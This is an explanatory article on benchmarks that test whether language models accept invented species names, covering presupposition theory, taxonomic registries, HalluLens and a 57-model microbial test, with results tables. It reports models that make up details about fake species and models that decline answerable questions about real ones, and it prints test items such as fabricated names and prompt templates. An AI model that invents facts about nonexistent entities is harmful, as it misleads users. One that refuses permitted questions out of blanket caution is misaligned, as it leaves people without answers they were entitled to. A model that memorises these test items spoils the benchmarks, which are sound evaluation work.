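# Verifying that a named entity exists before answering: species names as a test of language models

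## Questions that assume a named thing exists

The question "What does *Penapis lusitanica* eat?" assumes that an animal called *Penapis lusitanica* exists. No such animal does. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) made up the name in *HalluLens* for a test of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The test asks models for information about things that do not exist, and a model does well if it declines to supply any.

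The name *Penapis lusitanica* looks plausible because the genus is real. *Penapis* is a genus of small bees from Chile. *Penapis larraini Packer, a new species of rophitine bee* (Packer 2012) described its fourth species, after *P. penai*, *P. toroi* and *P. moldenkei*. *Lusitanica* means "Portuguese" and appears in the names of many plants and animals. A model with some information about the genus could therefore produce a plausible reply, for instance that the bee visits the flowers of *Argylia*, which entomologists generally consider the host plants of *Penapis*. That detail would be accurate enough for the genus, but the reply would still be wrong because the species does not exist.

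### What the question presupposes

Linguists and philosophers call something a speaker takes for granted in this way a presupposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) counts names among the expressions that carry one. For example, "The author is Julius Seidensticker" presupposes that Julius Seidensticker exists. Presuppositions have a property called projection that sets them apart from the rest of a sentence's meaning. Someone who denies that *Penapis lusitanica* eats pollen, says that it may, or asks whether it does is not claiming that it eats pollen, but still presupposes that the species exists. A question can therefore pass on a false belief even though the person asking it asserts nothing.

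Listeners often accept what a speaker takes for granted and adjust their beliefs to fit, which linguists call accommodation. Between people this mostly works, since a person who mentions a bee by name usually has some reason to think it exists. A model that responds to a question about *Penapis lusitanica* by describing its diet has also accepted that the species exists, but with less justification.

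Philosophers have long disagreed about what goes wrong when a presupposition is false. The standard example is "The present King of France is bald", said when France has no king. Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, called the sentence "plainly false". On his analysis, it claims that France has a king, that it has only one, and that he is bald. The first claim is false, so the whole sentence is false. P. F. Strawson replied in 1950 that the speaker presupposes that the king exists but does not state it. Cohen (2008), in *Strawson*, a set of lecture notes, explains that on this view a speaker who fails to pick anyone out has attributed baldness to nobody, and what the speaker said is neither true nor false. Both philosophers were mainly concerned with descriptions, but the idea extends to proper names. Rumfitt (1998), in *Presupposition*, gives the example that "Kepler died in misery" presupposes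 that Kepler existed. The dispute matters a little for species too. Suppose someone asks "Does *Penapis lusitanica* eat pollen?" If no such bee exists, a follower of Russell could say "no" and be strictly correct, but the asker would conclude that the bee exists and eats something else. Strawson's account makes it clearer why "no" is a poor reply. The question presupposes that the bee exists, and a useful reply has to correct that before it addresses pollen.

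### Answer, correct, or say what could not be verified

Whoever receives such a question is in one of three situations, and each calls for a different reply.

- The evidence shows that the thing exists. A good reply answers the question. *Penapis toroi* visits the flowers of *Nolana*, where Packer collected it in abundance, and a warning that the species might not be real would only mislead.
- The evidence shows that the name is wrong, or that somebody invented it. A good reply corrects the name. Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, coined *Solispira lumina* as a fake bacterium, and anyone who knows this should say so. If the asker has merely misspelled a real name, the reply can give the right spelling and then the answer.
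- Nothing available settles the matter. A good reply states what could not be verified and, if there was a search, where. It does not supply a diet, and it does not announce that the species is fictitious.

A false premise is easy to confuse with an unsettled one, and Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) insist on the distinction in *MultiHoax*, a collection of test questions with false premises. "How many eyes does the sun have?" assumes something plainly false. The assumption behind "When is Steven Universe Season 5 coming to Hulu?" can be false this year and true the next, so they do not want such questions in a test of false premises. They also object to an earlier dataset built by replacing one entity's name with that of a similar entity, because the swap can leave it unclear whether the premise is false or merely unverifiable.

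That objection carries over to species names. Bang and colleagues know that *Penapis lusitanica* is a fake because they made it up. A model working from its training alone has much less evidence, because the names of many real beetles are unfamiliar too. The accurate reply is then "I don't know of a species by that name", because "there is no such species" claims more than the evidence supports. The name itself may contain clues. A Portuguese epithet on a genus of Chilean bees is a fair reason for suspicion, but it isn't proof, since *Scilla peruviana* is a Mediterranean plant.

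Models often treat claims they cannot verify as false. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, extracted presuppositions from questions about cancer and had models judge whether each one was true. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with web search switched on, rejected 96 of the 100 false presuppositions but accepted only 36 of the 116 true ones. It did better on simpler facts from Wikidata, a public database of facts about named things, where it accepted 229 of 300 true presuppositions. They conclude that the models reject whatever they cannot prove, a habit that looks like vigilance when a test contains only false presuppositions.

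### How scientific names work

The scientific name of a species is a two-word name called a binomial. The first word gives the genus, and the second, the species epithet, identifies one species within it. In *Penapis larraini* the epithet honours Horacio Larrain, who collected the first specimens that Packer saw. Taxonomists, the biologists who classify and name organisms, often add the name's author and year of publication, as in *Penapis larraini* Packer, 2012.

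A registry is any maintained database of names that people or programs can query. A typical record, *Penapis larraini Packer, 2012* (Moure, 2022), is part of an online catalogue of the bees of Central and South America. It lists this bee's name with its author, the article that introduced the name, the collections that hold the type specimens (the specimens that fix what the name applies to) and the place in Chile where they came from. Some registries record only that somebody published a name, others record which name taxonomists currently use for an organism, and some do both.

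One organism may have several names. Remsen (2016), in *The use and limits of scientific names in biological informatics*, gives the example of *Antilocapra anteflexa*, an antelope that Gray described in 1855 from a pair of horns. Taxonomists now generally consider the horns a variant of those of the pronghorn, *Antilocapra americana*, which Ord had described in 1815. *Antilocapra americana* is therefore the accepted name, the one a registry currently treats as correct, and *Antilocapra anteflexa* is a synonym. Someone who asks what *Antilocapra anteflexa* eats is asking about a real animal, so a helpful reply mentions the current name and describes the pronghorn's diet.

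A misspelling is a simpler problem. The squid *Loligo pealeii* also appears in print as *Loligo pealei* and *Loligo pealii*, but Remsen accepts only *pealeii*. An exact search for either of the other spellings can miss everything filed under the accepted one, so many name services offer fuzzy matching, which also finds names that differ slightly from the query.

Homonyms cause the opposite problem, because one spelling refers to two organisms. *Agathis montana* is both a wasp and a conifer. Zoologists and botanists follow separate naming codes, so neither use displaces the other. Adding the author's name distinguishes them. In another of Remsen's examples, *Aotus* Smith, 1805 is a genus of legumes and *Aotus* Illiger, 1811 is a genus of monkeys.

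Misspellings and synonyms are common in plant records. *The taxonomic name resolution service* (Boyle, Hopkins and colleagues, 2013) describes a compilation of 308,000 plant observations from the Americas that contained 22,100 different species names. After the compilers corrected the misspellings and replaced the synonyms, 12,980 accepted species remained. Botanists had recorded the other names, roughly two in five, for plants that someone had actually found. Anyone who treated every name missing from a list of accepted names as an invention would have made thousands of mistakes with this dataset.

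### Names and organisms

Remsen argues more broadly that compilations of names "represent a list of names, not lists of species". A name refers to organisms only through a concept, a biologist's idea of which organisms belong together, and either can change without the other. For decades, *Pneumocystis carinii* was the name of a fungus that infects dogs, rats and people. In 2002, genetic analysis led taxonomists to split off the human pathogen as *Pneumocystis jiroveci*. The older name stayed in use for the rest, so whether "*Pneumocystis carinii* causes pneumonia in people" is right depends on whether the writer meant the wider or the narrower concept.

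A published name may not correspond to a separate species. Gray published the name *Antilocapra anteflexa*, but there was no second species of pronghorn. Organisms can also exist before anyone names them. Packer expected further collecting in the fog-fed vegetation of the Chilean and Peruvian coast to turn up more undescribed bees, which presumably already lived there. "Does it exist?" is therefore two questions, whether anyone has published the name and whether it applies to an organism that taxonomists recognise. For *Penapis lusitanica*, the answer to both is no.

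### Why testers use species names

Species names are convenient for testing whether models detect the false assumption that a named thing exists. Binomials have a fixed form, so awkward phrasing doesn't give a fake away. Fakes are also easy to make. Bang and colleagues swapped words between names in the Integrated Taxonomic Information System (ITIS), a public registry of plants, animals, fungi and microbes. Testers can make a new batch for every run, so the questions cannot have appeared in a model's training data. *Addressing the sublime scale of the microbial world*, a 2021 article on the backlog of unnamed microbes, describes a program that combines Latin and Greek elements into grammatical names, and suggests that it could supply them "by the million". The names are intended for real bacteria, but the program can generate them whether or not the bacteria exist.

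Bang and colleagues could check that each species name they invented was not real by looking for it in the registry its parts had come from. When they invented businesses, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, they had to search the web to make sure that no such business existed.

This check is limited because no registry lists every published name, let alone every organism. The sources that Boyle and colleagues drew on had uneven coverage. Tropicos, the database of the Missouri Botanical Garden, held about 1.25 million plant names and covered the Americas comprehensively but the Old World only in part. Another source covered only the daisy family, but worldwide. A swapped name could therefore be a real one that the registry lacks, and a missing record is even weaker evidence if the search itself failed. The risk is small for most random combinations of genus and epithet, but it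 grows when testers choose epithets that suit the genus, which also make the most convincing fakes.

### Two ways to be wrong

A model can fail in two directions, by going along with a fake or by turning away a real question. Two fractions measure this:

- False acceptance rate = questions about fabricated names that the model treats as being about something real ÷ all questions about fabricated names.
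- False refusal rate = answerable questions about real things that the model declines to answer ÷ all answerable questions about real things.

The word "answerable" matters because many real species have diets that nobody has recorded, and a model that declines to guess has made no error. Both rates count "that species does not exist" and "I don't know that name" as abstention, a reply that declines to supply the requested facts, so they don't distinguish all three situations above.

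Suppose that a tester puts ten questions to three models, five about fabricated species and five answerable ones about real species.

| Model | Fakes treated as real | False acceptance rate | Real questions declined | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstains | 0 of 5 | 0% | 5 of 5 | 100% |
| Always answers | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| Abstains selectively | 1 of 5 | 20% | 1 of 5 | 20% |

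A model that always abstains has a false acceptance rate of zero, so a test consisting only of fabricated names would rank it first even though it is useless. Bang and colleagues found a similar problem with Google's Gemma models, which gave no information about invented medicines but also declined questions about real ones. Their score on the invented medicines therefore doesn't measure whether they could tell the two apart.

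How to weigh the two rates depends partly on how often people's questions contain false presuppositions. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found a false presupposition in about 13% of them. They scored replies from 1 to 5, then weighted questions with false presuppositions at 0.13 and the rest at 0.87. With those weights, asking the model the question directly did best. Telling it to look for false presuppositions first did worst, because the loss on the other questions outweighed the gain on the 13%.

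The sample of a hundred questions is small and includes false presuppositions of every kind, so at most 13% of the questions concern something that does not exist. The weighting also doesn't account for one error being worse than the other. Someone asking about the dose of a drug might accept several needless refusals to avoid one invented figure, whereas someone merely curious about bees might not.

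## Two hundred invented bacteria put to 57 models

*Solispira lumina* is one of 200 bacteria that Münch and colleagues invented to test 57 language models. They asked each model how much scientific knowledge exists about each species. The correct reply was "NA", the code for a name that the model does not recognise. In about a third of the replies, the models instead rated the knowledge as limited, moderate or extensive.

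The models came out between 2023 and 2025. Some were small enough to run on a local computer, and others, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, were among the strongest of their time. None could search the web or query a registry during the test, so their answers had to come from their training.

### Four kinds of invented name

Münch and colleagues made 50 names with each of four recipes. On the paper's companion website, *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues place the recipes on a scale from obviously fake to plausible even to a taxonomist.

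| Recipe | Examples |
|---|---|
| Two English words | Amber Field, Crimson Horizon |
| Two Latin or Latin-looking words | *Solispira lumina*, *Corpus magnum* |
| Real genus, invented epithet | *Mycobacterium ferrum*, *Escherichia phantasmus* |
| Invented genus, real epithet | *Temporibacter coli*, *Pseudobacterium coli* |

The English pairs, such as Amber Field, serve as a control because a model that accepts them as bacteria will probably accept any name. *Mycobacterium ferrum* might fool a microbiologist who had not kept up with the journals, but Amber Field would not.

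The order of the last two recipes is debatable. A real genus gives a model true information to draw on, as *Penapis* does for the invented bee. *Mycobacterium* includes the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, and much of what is true of the genus would sound right for *M. ferrum*. The epithet *coli* means "of the colon" and gives a model much less to draw on, so *Temporibacter coli* may well be the less convincing fake.

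A few names also contain clues that they are invented. *Phantasmus* suggests a phantom, and *Pseudobacterium* means "false bacterium", although "pseudo" is a weak clue because real genera such as *Pseudomonas* use it too. None of the methods for inventing names combines a real genus with a real epithet from another species, which is how Bang and colleagues made *Penapis lusitanica*.

According to Münch and colleagues, none of the names appears in any recognised database, including the List of Prokaryotic Names with Standing in Nomenclature, a registry of bacterial names. This check is stronger for bacteria than it would be for beetles. New bacterial names gain official standing only through the *International Journal of Systematic and Evolutionary Microbiology*, so registry curators have one main source to check.

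### Three prompts, two of them with an "NA" option

Münch and colleagues wrote three versions of the question, which they call templates. MicrobeLLM, the platform they built for the test, displays their full wording.

- The short prompt has three labels, "limited", "moderate" and "extensive", with a line of explanation for each. It has no label for an unrecognised name, and the platform's notes even class "NA" as a low-quality reply. A model that follows the instructions has to claim that some information exists about Amber Field.
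- The medium prompt explains each label in a paragraph and adds "NA". The model should choose "NA" if the name "is not a real or recognized bacterial strain", or if it has no information to go on.
- The long prompt keeps "NA" and the warning that the name may not be real, but defines the other labels mostly by numbers. "Limited" means fewer than five strains and fewer than ten scientific articles, for instance, and "extensive" means more than ten strains and more than fifty articles. It also names example species for each level.

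Münch and colleagues compared the prompts on a few models. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, falsely accepted 196 of the 200 names (98%) with the short prompt. The medium prompt, which added the "NA" option and the warning, lowered the total by only one name, to 195 (97.5%). The long prompt lowered it to 148 (74%).

The medium prompt's result also shows that the form of a name had little effect on this model's answers. The model got only five names right, so it must have accepted at least 45 of the 50 English pairs, even though the prompt included a warning that a name might not be real.

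Something in the long prompt helped with another 47 names. The numbers may have given the model a more definite standard to apply, or the example species may have shown it what a real name looks like. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The medium prompt also asks about strains while the other two ask about species, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

Münch and colleagues report error rates of 1.5%, 0.5% and 0% on the short, medium and long prompts for larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. These rates are hard to interpret. The short prompt has no correct label for a fake, so a rate of 1.5% means either that the models nearly always replied outside the permitted labels or that "limited" did not count as an error in this comparison. The 0% on the long prompt also seems inconsistent with the main results, where the best of all 57 models scored 0.5%. The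 figures suggest that the larger models had little room to improve. Münch and colleagues think longer prompts may help small models more than large ones, but one small model is weak evidence for that.

### A third of the replies accepted a fake

The main test used only the long prompt. Putting 200 names to 57 models should give 11,400 replies, and Münch and colleagues counted 11,399:

- 7,526 replies (66%) were "NA", the correct rejection.
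- 3,835 replies (33.6%) were false acceptances, which Münch and colleagues call hallucinations.
- 38 replies (0.3%) were failures with no usable result.

The false acceptance rate ranged from 0.5% to 92% across the models. The best was gpt-5-nano, a small model in OpenAI's GPT-5 family, which rejected 199 of the 200 names. GPT-5 rejected 195, and xAI's Grok 4 rejected 192. The worst was Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, which rejected 16.

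Larger and newer models generally did better, but size did not fully explain the results. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a large and widely used model, had a moderate false acceptance rate. The smaller gpt-5-nano did at least as well as the full GPT-5, though the gap of four names is too small to rank them. gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, was among the best performers.

The average of 33.6% depends heavily on which models were included. It gives an old model with three billion parameters the same weight as GPT-5, and would fall if the small models were dropped. Münch and colleagues expect individual rankings to change as developers release new models, and the panel has no models from 2026. The range is more informative than the average because it shows that some models could already reject nearly every invented name from memory.

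The average also mixes four kinds of name that are unlikely to be equally hard. Suppose that every model had rejected every English pair. All 3,835 false acceptances would then have come from the other 150 names, and the rate for those would be

3,835 ÷ (57 × 150) = 44.9%.

If the English pairs were the easiest, as their designers intended, the average rate for names in Latin form was between 33.6% and 45%. Llama 3.2 3B, the weakest model, rejected only 16 names in total, so it accepted at least 34 of the 50 English pairs.

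### How bad is "limited"?

Münch and colleagues count "limited" as a false acceptance, just like "extensive". But an invented species fits the long prompt's definition of "limited" rather well, because it has fewer than five strains, fewer than ten articles and no complete genome, and no culture collection holds it. Only the last sentence of the prompt makes "NA" the right choice. A model that replies "limited" may have treated the species as real but obscure, or it may have applied the numerical criteria literally.

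The project's website penalizes "limited" less than the paper does. Its *Score Calculation* page gives three points for "NA" or a refusal, two for "limited", one for the middle label and none for "extensive", then averages over the names. A model that called every fake "limited" would score two out of three there, but would have a false acceptance rate of 100% in the paper. The website also reports that, when only the two higher ratings count as errors, the strongest models erred on at most 0.5% of the names and the weakest on about 65%.

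The paper's count better measures how often models accept a false presupposition, since an answer that little is known about *Temporibacter coli* still treats the species as real. The website's lower figures show that many of the errors were fairly mild.

### Ratings are not descriptions

The test asked models to rate their knowledge of invented bacteria, not to describe them, so the ratings are only indirect evidence of how a model would answer a question such as where *Temporibacter coli* lives. A model might choose "limited" and then decline to give details, or it might choose "NA" and still describe the organism confidently when asked about it directly. *HalluLens* tests direct questions of this kind, using swapped names.

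Münch and colleagues do have evidence that the ratings are informative. In another part of the study, models had to state the traits of real bacteria, such as their shape, whether they move and how they respond to Gram staining, a dye test that sorts bacteria by their cell walls. The models were scored on balanced accuracy, which averages the success rate over the possible answers so a model gains nothing by always guessing the most common one. Scores averaged 72.6% for species that models had rated "limited", 76.2% for "moderate" and 79.7% for "extensive".

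A gain of seven points from bottom to top is small, and the benefit varied by trait. When Münch and colleagues kept only the species rated "extensive" and chose the best model for each trait, balanced accuracy rose from 69.5% to 98.1% on Gram staining but fell by seven points on tolerance of extreme environments.

They also checked a sample of new trait assignments against the literature, with help from an AI system that could search the web. The literature supported 21 of the 26 assignments in the "extensive" group that had a clear result. The errors mostly concerned features such as cell shape, where a model can generalise too freely from the genus. Generalising in the same way would produce a fluent and mostly plausible account of *Mycobacterium ferrum*.

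The trait prompt did not allow "NA", so that a model could not raise its score by skipping hard species. Münch and colleagues report using this prompt only on real bacteria. On the invented ones, it would have forced every model to make up an answer, which is a poor test of whether a model would do so when allowed to answer "NA".

The long prompt warns that the species may not exist, which people rarely do when they ask about one, so this is another reason not to treat 33.6% as the rate for ordinary conversation. It is unclear whether the rate would be higher without the warning, since Llama 3 8B accepted nearly as many fakes on the medium prompt, which has the warning, as on the short prompt, which does not. Adding a warning to every question could also do harm, because Wang and colleagues found that telling a model to look for false presuppositions made its other replies worse.

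### The same prompt on real bacteria

Results on real names help to distinguish models that recognize names from models that are only cautious. Münch and colleagues reran the long prompt on 22 of the models with the names of 3,884 real bacteria whose traits are comparatively well documented.

GPT-4 and gpt-5-nano replied "NA" to around twice as many real species as the other models did, so at least part of gpt-5-nano's near-perfect score on the invented species may come from general caution. It doesn't abstain on everything, and the number of real species it answered with "NA" may still be small. But its false acceptance rate of 0.5% should be quoted alongside its higher rate of "NA" replies to real species.

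These "NA" replies don't help someone asking about a real bacterium with published traits, so in practice each one is close to a false refusal. But "NA" may accurately reflect what the model knows. Münch and colleagues acknowledge that no answer key exists for how much a model knows, so they used two indirect checks.

The first was whether the models agreed with one another. For each species they calculated the Shannon entropy of the ratings,

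H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of models that chose label *i*. If every model chooses the same label, H is 0. An even split between two labels gives log 2, or about 0.69, and an even split among all four gives log 4, or about 1.39.

| Different labels that a species received | Number of species |
|---|---|
| One | 91 |
| Two | 1,046 |
| Three | 2,291 |
| All four | 456 |

Only 91 species, about 2%, received the same rating from all 22 models, though a single different rating was enough to exclude a species. The disagreement is more striking for the 456 species in the last row, where at least one model did not recognise a name that another rated as extensively studied.

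The unanimous ratings make sense. All the models rated *Escherichia coli* and *Klebsiella pneumoniae* "extensive" and newer species such as *Chryseobacterium endophyticum*, described in 2017, "limited". Münch and colleagues trace many of the disagreements to the names. Taxonomists had recently moved *Metamycoplasma arthritidis* to a different genus, so most of the writing about it uses an older name. Small spelling differences, such as *terra* and *terrae*, and the "pseudo" in *Rhodopseudomonas pseudopalustris* also led to disagreements. A model may therefore have learned a good deal about an organism and still reply "NA" because it doesn't connect that information with the organism's current name.

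For the second check, Münch and colleagues searched Google for each name and compared the number of results with the models' ratings. *E. coli* had 118 million results and *Qipengyuania xiamenensis* had four. They measured the match with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. GPT-4 scored 0.704. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, scored 0.362, largely because it rated 1,391 species "extensive", compared with only 111 for GPT-4.

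This correlation excludes "NA" replies, so a model that abstains on obscure species is not scored on them. Münch and colleagues suspect that this caution partly explains the high correlations of GPT-4 and gpt-5-nano.

The number of Google results for a species is a reasonable guide to how much a model could have read about it, but weak evidence of whether it exists. *Q. xiamenensis* is real but has only four results. A model that replied "NA" to every rare name would do very well on the 200 fakes and badly on bacteria like this one. The most informative test would compare the fakes with equally obscure real species. A separate benchmark, PhantomBench, includes rare real entities for this purpose.

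### Classifying real species is a different skill

Models can look far more reliable when every name in a test is real. *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (Uryu, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 21,955 species from the Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's assessment of extinction risk. Again, none of the models could search the web. They averaged 94.9% accuracy on multiple-choice questions about classification, from kingdom down to family.

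That figure combines two versions of the task. The models scored 98.0% with random groups as the wrong options and 91.8% with closely related ones. Both are good results, and they cover thousands of plants, fishes and amphibians that few people have heard of.

However, the test did not measure how models handle invented names, because every species in it was real and every question had a correct option. A model could also do well without any information about the species, because the genus is often enough to identify the family. For example, a model asked to classify *Penapis lusitanica*, an invented species, could correctly place *Penapis* in the bee family Halictidae without checking whether the species exists.

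Uryu found that the models did much worse on facts about individual species. When they listed the countries where a species lives, about 77% of the countries they named were wrong. They picked the right extinction-risk category 27.2% of the time, below the 32.2% they would have got by always choosing the most common one. Evidently, the models could identify which group a name belongs to and still give wrong details about the species, even when it was real.

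## HalluLens: species names made by swapping real ones

Bang and colleagues at Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology released the HalluLens benchmark in April 2025. One of its three new tasks, NonExistentRefusal, uses prompts such as "I want to know more about animal Penapis lusitanica". The prompts include no "NA" option and no warning that the name may be false. Bang and colleagues tested 13 models from 2024, and nine accepted more than half of the names made by mixing real ones.

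The benchmark defines this type of hallucination as text that the model's training data does not support. Outsiders cannot search the training data of most models, so the task uses questions about things that should not appear in any model's training data.

### Two sets of invented names

The first set, MixedEntities, has 2,000 names in each of four domains: animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. The recipe has three steps.

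1. Take the names of real organisms from ITIS and the names of real medicines from a list of about 250,000 drugs.
2. Swap words between names in the same domain. *Penapis lusitanica* has the genus of one animal and the epithet of another.
3. Look up each result in the source its parts came from, and discard any name that is already there.

Swapping can produce ungrammatical names. An epithet that is a Latin adjective should agree in gender with its genus, as *lusitanica* does with the feminine *Penapis*. Two of the paper's other examples, *Psychomyiella retortus* and *Cheumatopsyche cingulatus*, attach masculine epithets to feminine genera. A model could use this mismatch as evidence that a name is invented, but the evidence is weak because real names sometimes break the rule too.

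The second set, GeneratedEntities, contains names of businesses, events and product brands made up by language models. In one prompt, the writer is opening a business in a given city and needs a name that sounds familiar but does not yet exist there. Models often recognised names they had invented, so two models proposed names and a third combined them. Even so, Mistral Nemo, a small model from the French company Mistral, did best on its own inventions but still accepted 74.62% of them. After the web search for names already in use, the set held 1,950 names.

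### How a judge model scores the replies

The ten prompt templates include questions ("What do you know about the plant ...?") and requests ("I'd like to learn more about ..."). All of them state what kind of thing the name refers to. A prompt about a plant, for example, presupposes that the name belongs to a plant and that the plant exists.

Because the replies are free text, another model has to sort them. Llama 3.1 70B, a mid-sized model from Meta, marks each reply true if it treats the species or medicine as real and false otherwise. Its instructions include worked examples that give a good idea of which replies should be marked true.

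| Name in the prompt | What the reply does | Treats it as real? |
|---|---|---|
| *Psychomyiella retortus* | Describes a caddisfly and its larvae | Yes |
| *Cheumatopsyche cingulatus* | Calls it an earthworm | Yes |
| *Pseudopagurodes crinita* | Finds nothing on the species, then describes the genus | No |
| Trixide-H Tablet | Offers general information and recommends seeing a doctor | Yes |
| Dalevo-M Granules | Calls it a specific medication, but warns that the name isn't widely recognised | No |

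Accuracy doesn't affect the verdict. The earthworm reply is also wrong about the genus, since *Cheumatopsyche* is a genus of caddisflies, but it counts the same as the first reply. The amount of information doesn't matter either, since the reply about Trixide-H fails even though it contains no fact about the tablet. Elsewhere the paper defines false acceptance slightly differently, as a failure to abstain from providing information, and that reply might pass under this definition.

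Hedged replies are the hardest to score. When a prompt asked about the mixed name *Koponeniella brandegeei*, a Claude model from Anthropic replied that it was a species of flowering plant in the genus *Koponeniella*, native to Mexico. It added, "That's about all the factual information I can confidently provide". The genus is just the first half of the name. Mexico may come from the second half, because *brandegeei* honours the Brandegees, two American botanists, and appears in the names of many Mexican plants. The last sentence of the reply only expresses doubt about how much more the model could add. Someone who read the reply would still believe that the plant exists, so it counts as a false acceptance. The reply about Dalevo-M also hedges, but it expresses doubt about the product itself.

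A true-or-false verdict can't show that the *Koponeniella* reply is a milder error than a confident paragraph about caddisfly larvae. The "limited" rating in the test of invented bacteria had the same problem.

People checked 440 of the judge's verdicts, on replies from 11 models, and agreed with 94.77% of them. The remaining 5.23% hardly matters for a model that accepts nearly every fake, but it matters more for one with a measured acceptance rate of 11%. If the judge misread 5.23% of that model's replies, always in the same direction, the true rate could be as low as 6% or as high as 17%. The judge and the best-scoring model are also both Llama models, and the agreement rate is pooled over all 11 models, so it doesn't measure whether the judge was lenient towards other Llama models.

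Judges can also make the opposite error. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, rejected gpt-oss-120b as a hallucination detector because it labelled refusals and omissions as hallucinations. In a test like NonExistentRefusal, a judge with that fault would penalise refusals, which are the correct replies.

### Results for models from 2024

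The table lists both false acceptance rates from NonExistentRefusal. The last column comes from PreciseWikiQA, another HalluLens task, which has 5,000 short factual questions drawn from Wikipedia. All figures are percentages, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Mixed names accepted | Generated names accepted | Wikipedia questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.48 | 2.28 | 56.77 |
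| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.78 | 6.58 | 83.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.73 | 7.32 | 52.03 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48.12 | 11.16 | 15.93 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.70 | 21.47 | 22.89 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.49 | 13.40 | 56.68 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60.97 | 20.94 | 19.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.46 | 34.24 | 13.85 |
| GPT-4o | 65.89 | 18.74 | 4.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.86 | 14.77 | 20.01 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 69.08 | 10.43 | 63.64 |
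| Mistral Nemo | 90.87 | 76.12 | 1.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 94.74 | 77.98 | 7.77 |

Every model accepted generated names less often than mixed ones, at average rates of 24% and 58%. HalluLens contradicts this in one sentence, which reports more false acceptances for generated names, and elsewhere defines the rate backwards, as the share of fakes that the model does not believe in. Its tables and its discussion of individual models make sense only if a high rate means that many fakes were accepted.

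Mixed names may be harder because both halves are real. The genus, the epithet or both probably appeared in the model's training data, whereas little in a generated bookshop name like Storyhouse would be familiar. Partial familiarity seems to matter among the generated names too. Bang and colleagues grouped cities and countries by how often they appear in books, and their chart shows that models most often accepted invented businesses and events when the place was in the middle group. They suggest that models can detect when they have little information about a place, and have enough about famous places to detect a fake, but are uncertain about those in between.

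The averages for mixed names also hide large differences between domains. The appendix gives these false acceptance rates, again in percent:

| Model | Medicines | Animals | Plants | Bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 9.23 | 10.88 | 14.00 | 11.80 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 21.03 | 19.48 | 71.33 | 80.60 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 10.83 | 61.88 | 75.62 | 93.62 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.00 | 77.98 | 76.05 | 89.83 |
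| GPT-4o | 21.83 | 68.22 | 82.10 | 91.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 90.30 | 93.38 | 98.55 | 96.73 |
| Average of all 13 | 29.1 | 53.8 | 70.9 | 77.6 |

Medicines lower most of the averages, which therefore understate how often models accepted fake species. Without medicines, GPT-4o's rate rises from 65.89% to 80.6%, and Gemma 2 27B's from 60.97% to 81.3%. Bang and colleagues entered Gemma's zero for medicines by hand, instead of using the judge's result, after reading a sample of the model's blanket refusals to discuss medicines. Claude 3 Sonnet's low rate on medicines may also partly reflect caution about medical advice, since it accepted nearly all the fake bacteria.

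GPT-4o's 91.42% on bacteria is much worse than its moderate result in the test by Münch and colleagues. That test offered an "NA" option and a warning, and it included no names that joined a real genus to a real epithet. Either difference could explain the gap, but the comparison is a reason not to treat a model's good score at rating its own knowledge as evidence of how it will answer ordinary questions.

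### Does caution explain the low rates?

Llama 3.1 405B has easily the best score on mixed names, but it also declined 56.77% of the Wikipedia questions. It answered 32% of them correctly and about 12% wrongly, while GPT-4o declined 4%, answered 53% correctly and got about 43% wrong. Llama is therefore the better choice when avoiding wrong answers matters more than getting as many right ones as possible.

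HalluLens calls these refusals false because it assumes the answers were in the training data, but a model can fail to retain what it was trained on. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) uses PreciseWikiQA to measure whether models refuse when they cannot recall the answer accurately. By that standard, some of Llama's refusals were correct.

Caution explains part of the ranking. Across the 13 models, those that declined more Wikipedia questions also tended to reject more mixed names (Spearman correlation of about 0.59). From Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to Llama 3.3 70B, refusals on Wikipedia questions fell from 52% to 20% and correct answers rose from 30% to 40%, but acceptance of mixed names rose from 41% to 67%.

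The Claude models don't fit this pattern. Claude 3 Sonnet declined almost exactly as many Wikipedia questions as Llama 3.1 405B, yet it accepted five times as many mixed names. Claude 3 Haiku declined even more questions and accepted 69% of the mixed names. A model can evidently be cautious about precise facts and still accept a species name without question. Llama's low acceptance rate therefore probably reflects more than a general habit of refusing.

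PreciseWikiQA can't show how much more, because asking who relieved General MacArthur is very different from asking for a description of an obscure caddisfly. As with the invented bacteria, the test lacks a control set of equally obscure real species, and Llama 3.1 405B might decline most of those too. *PhantomBench* (2026) suggests that this worry is reasonable, since models that abstained more on non-existent concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones. Some models released after 2024 also abstain heavily. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built from a database of linked facts, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions.

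### Reruns on other models

Guo and Tan (2026), in *Lost in Diffusion*, repeated the test on small open models, mainly to study diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in repeated steps instead of writing it from left to right. They made 2,000 new names from ITIS and a medicine list, and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge the replies. Gemini's judgments matched those of human annotators 91% of the time on a sample of 100 replies.

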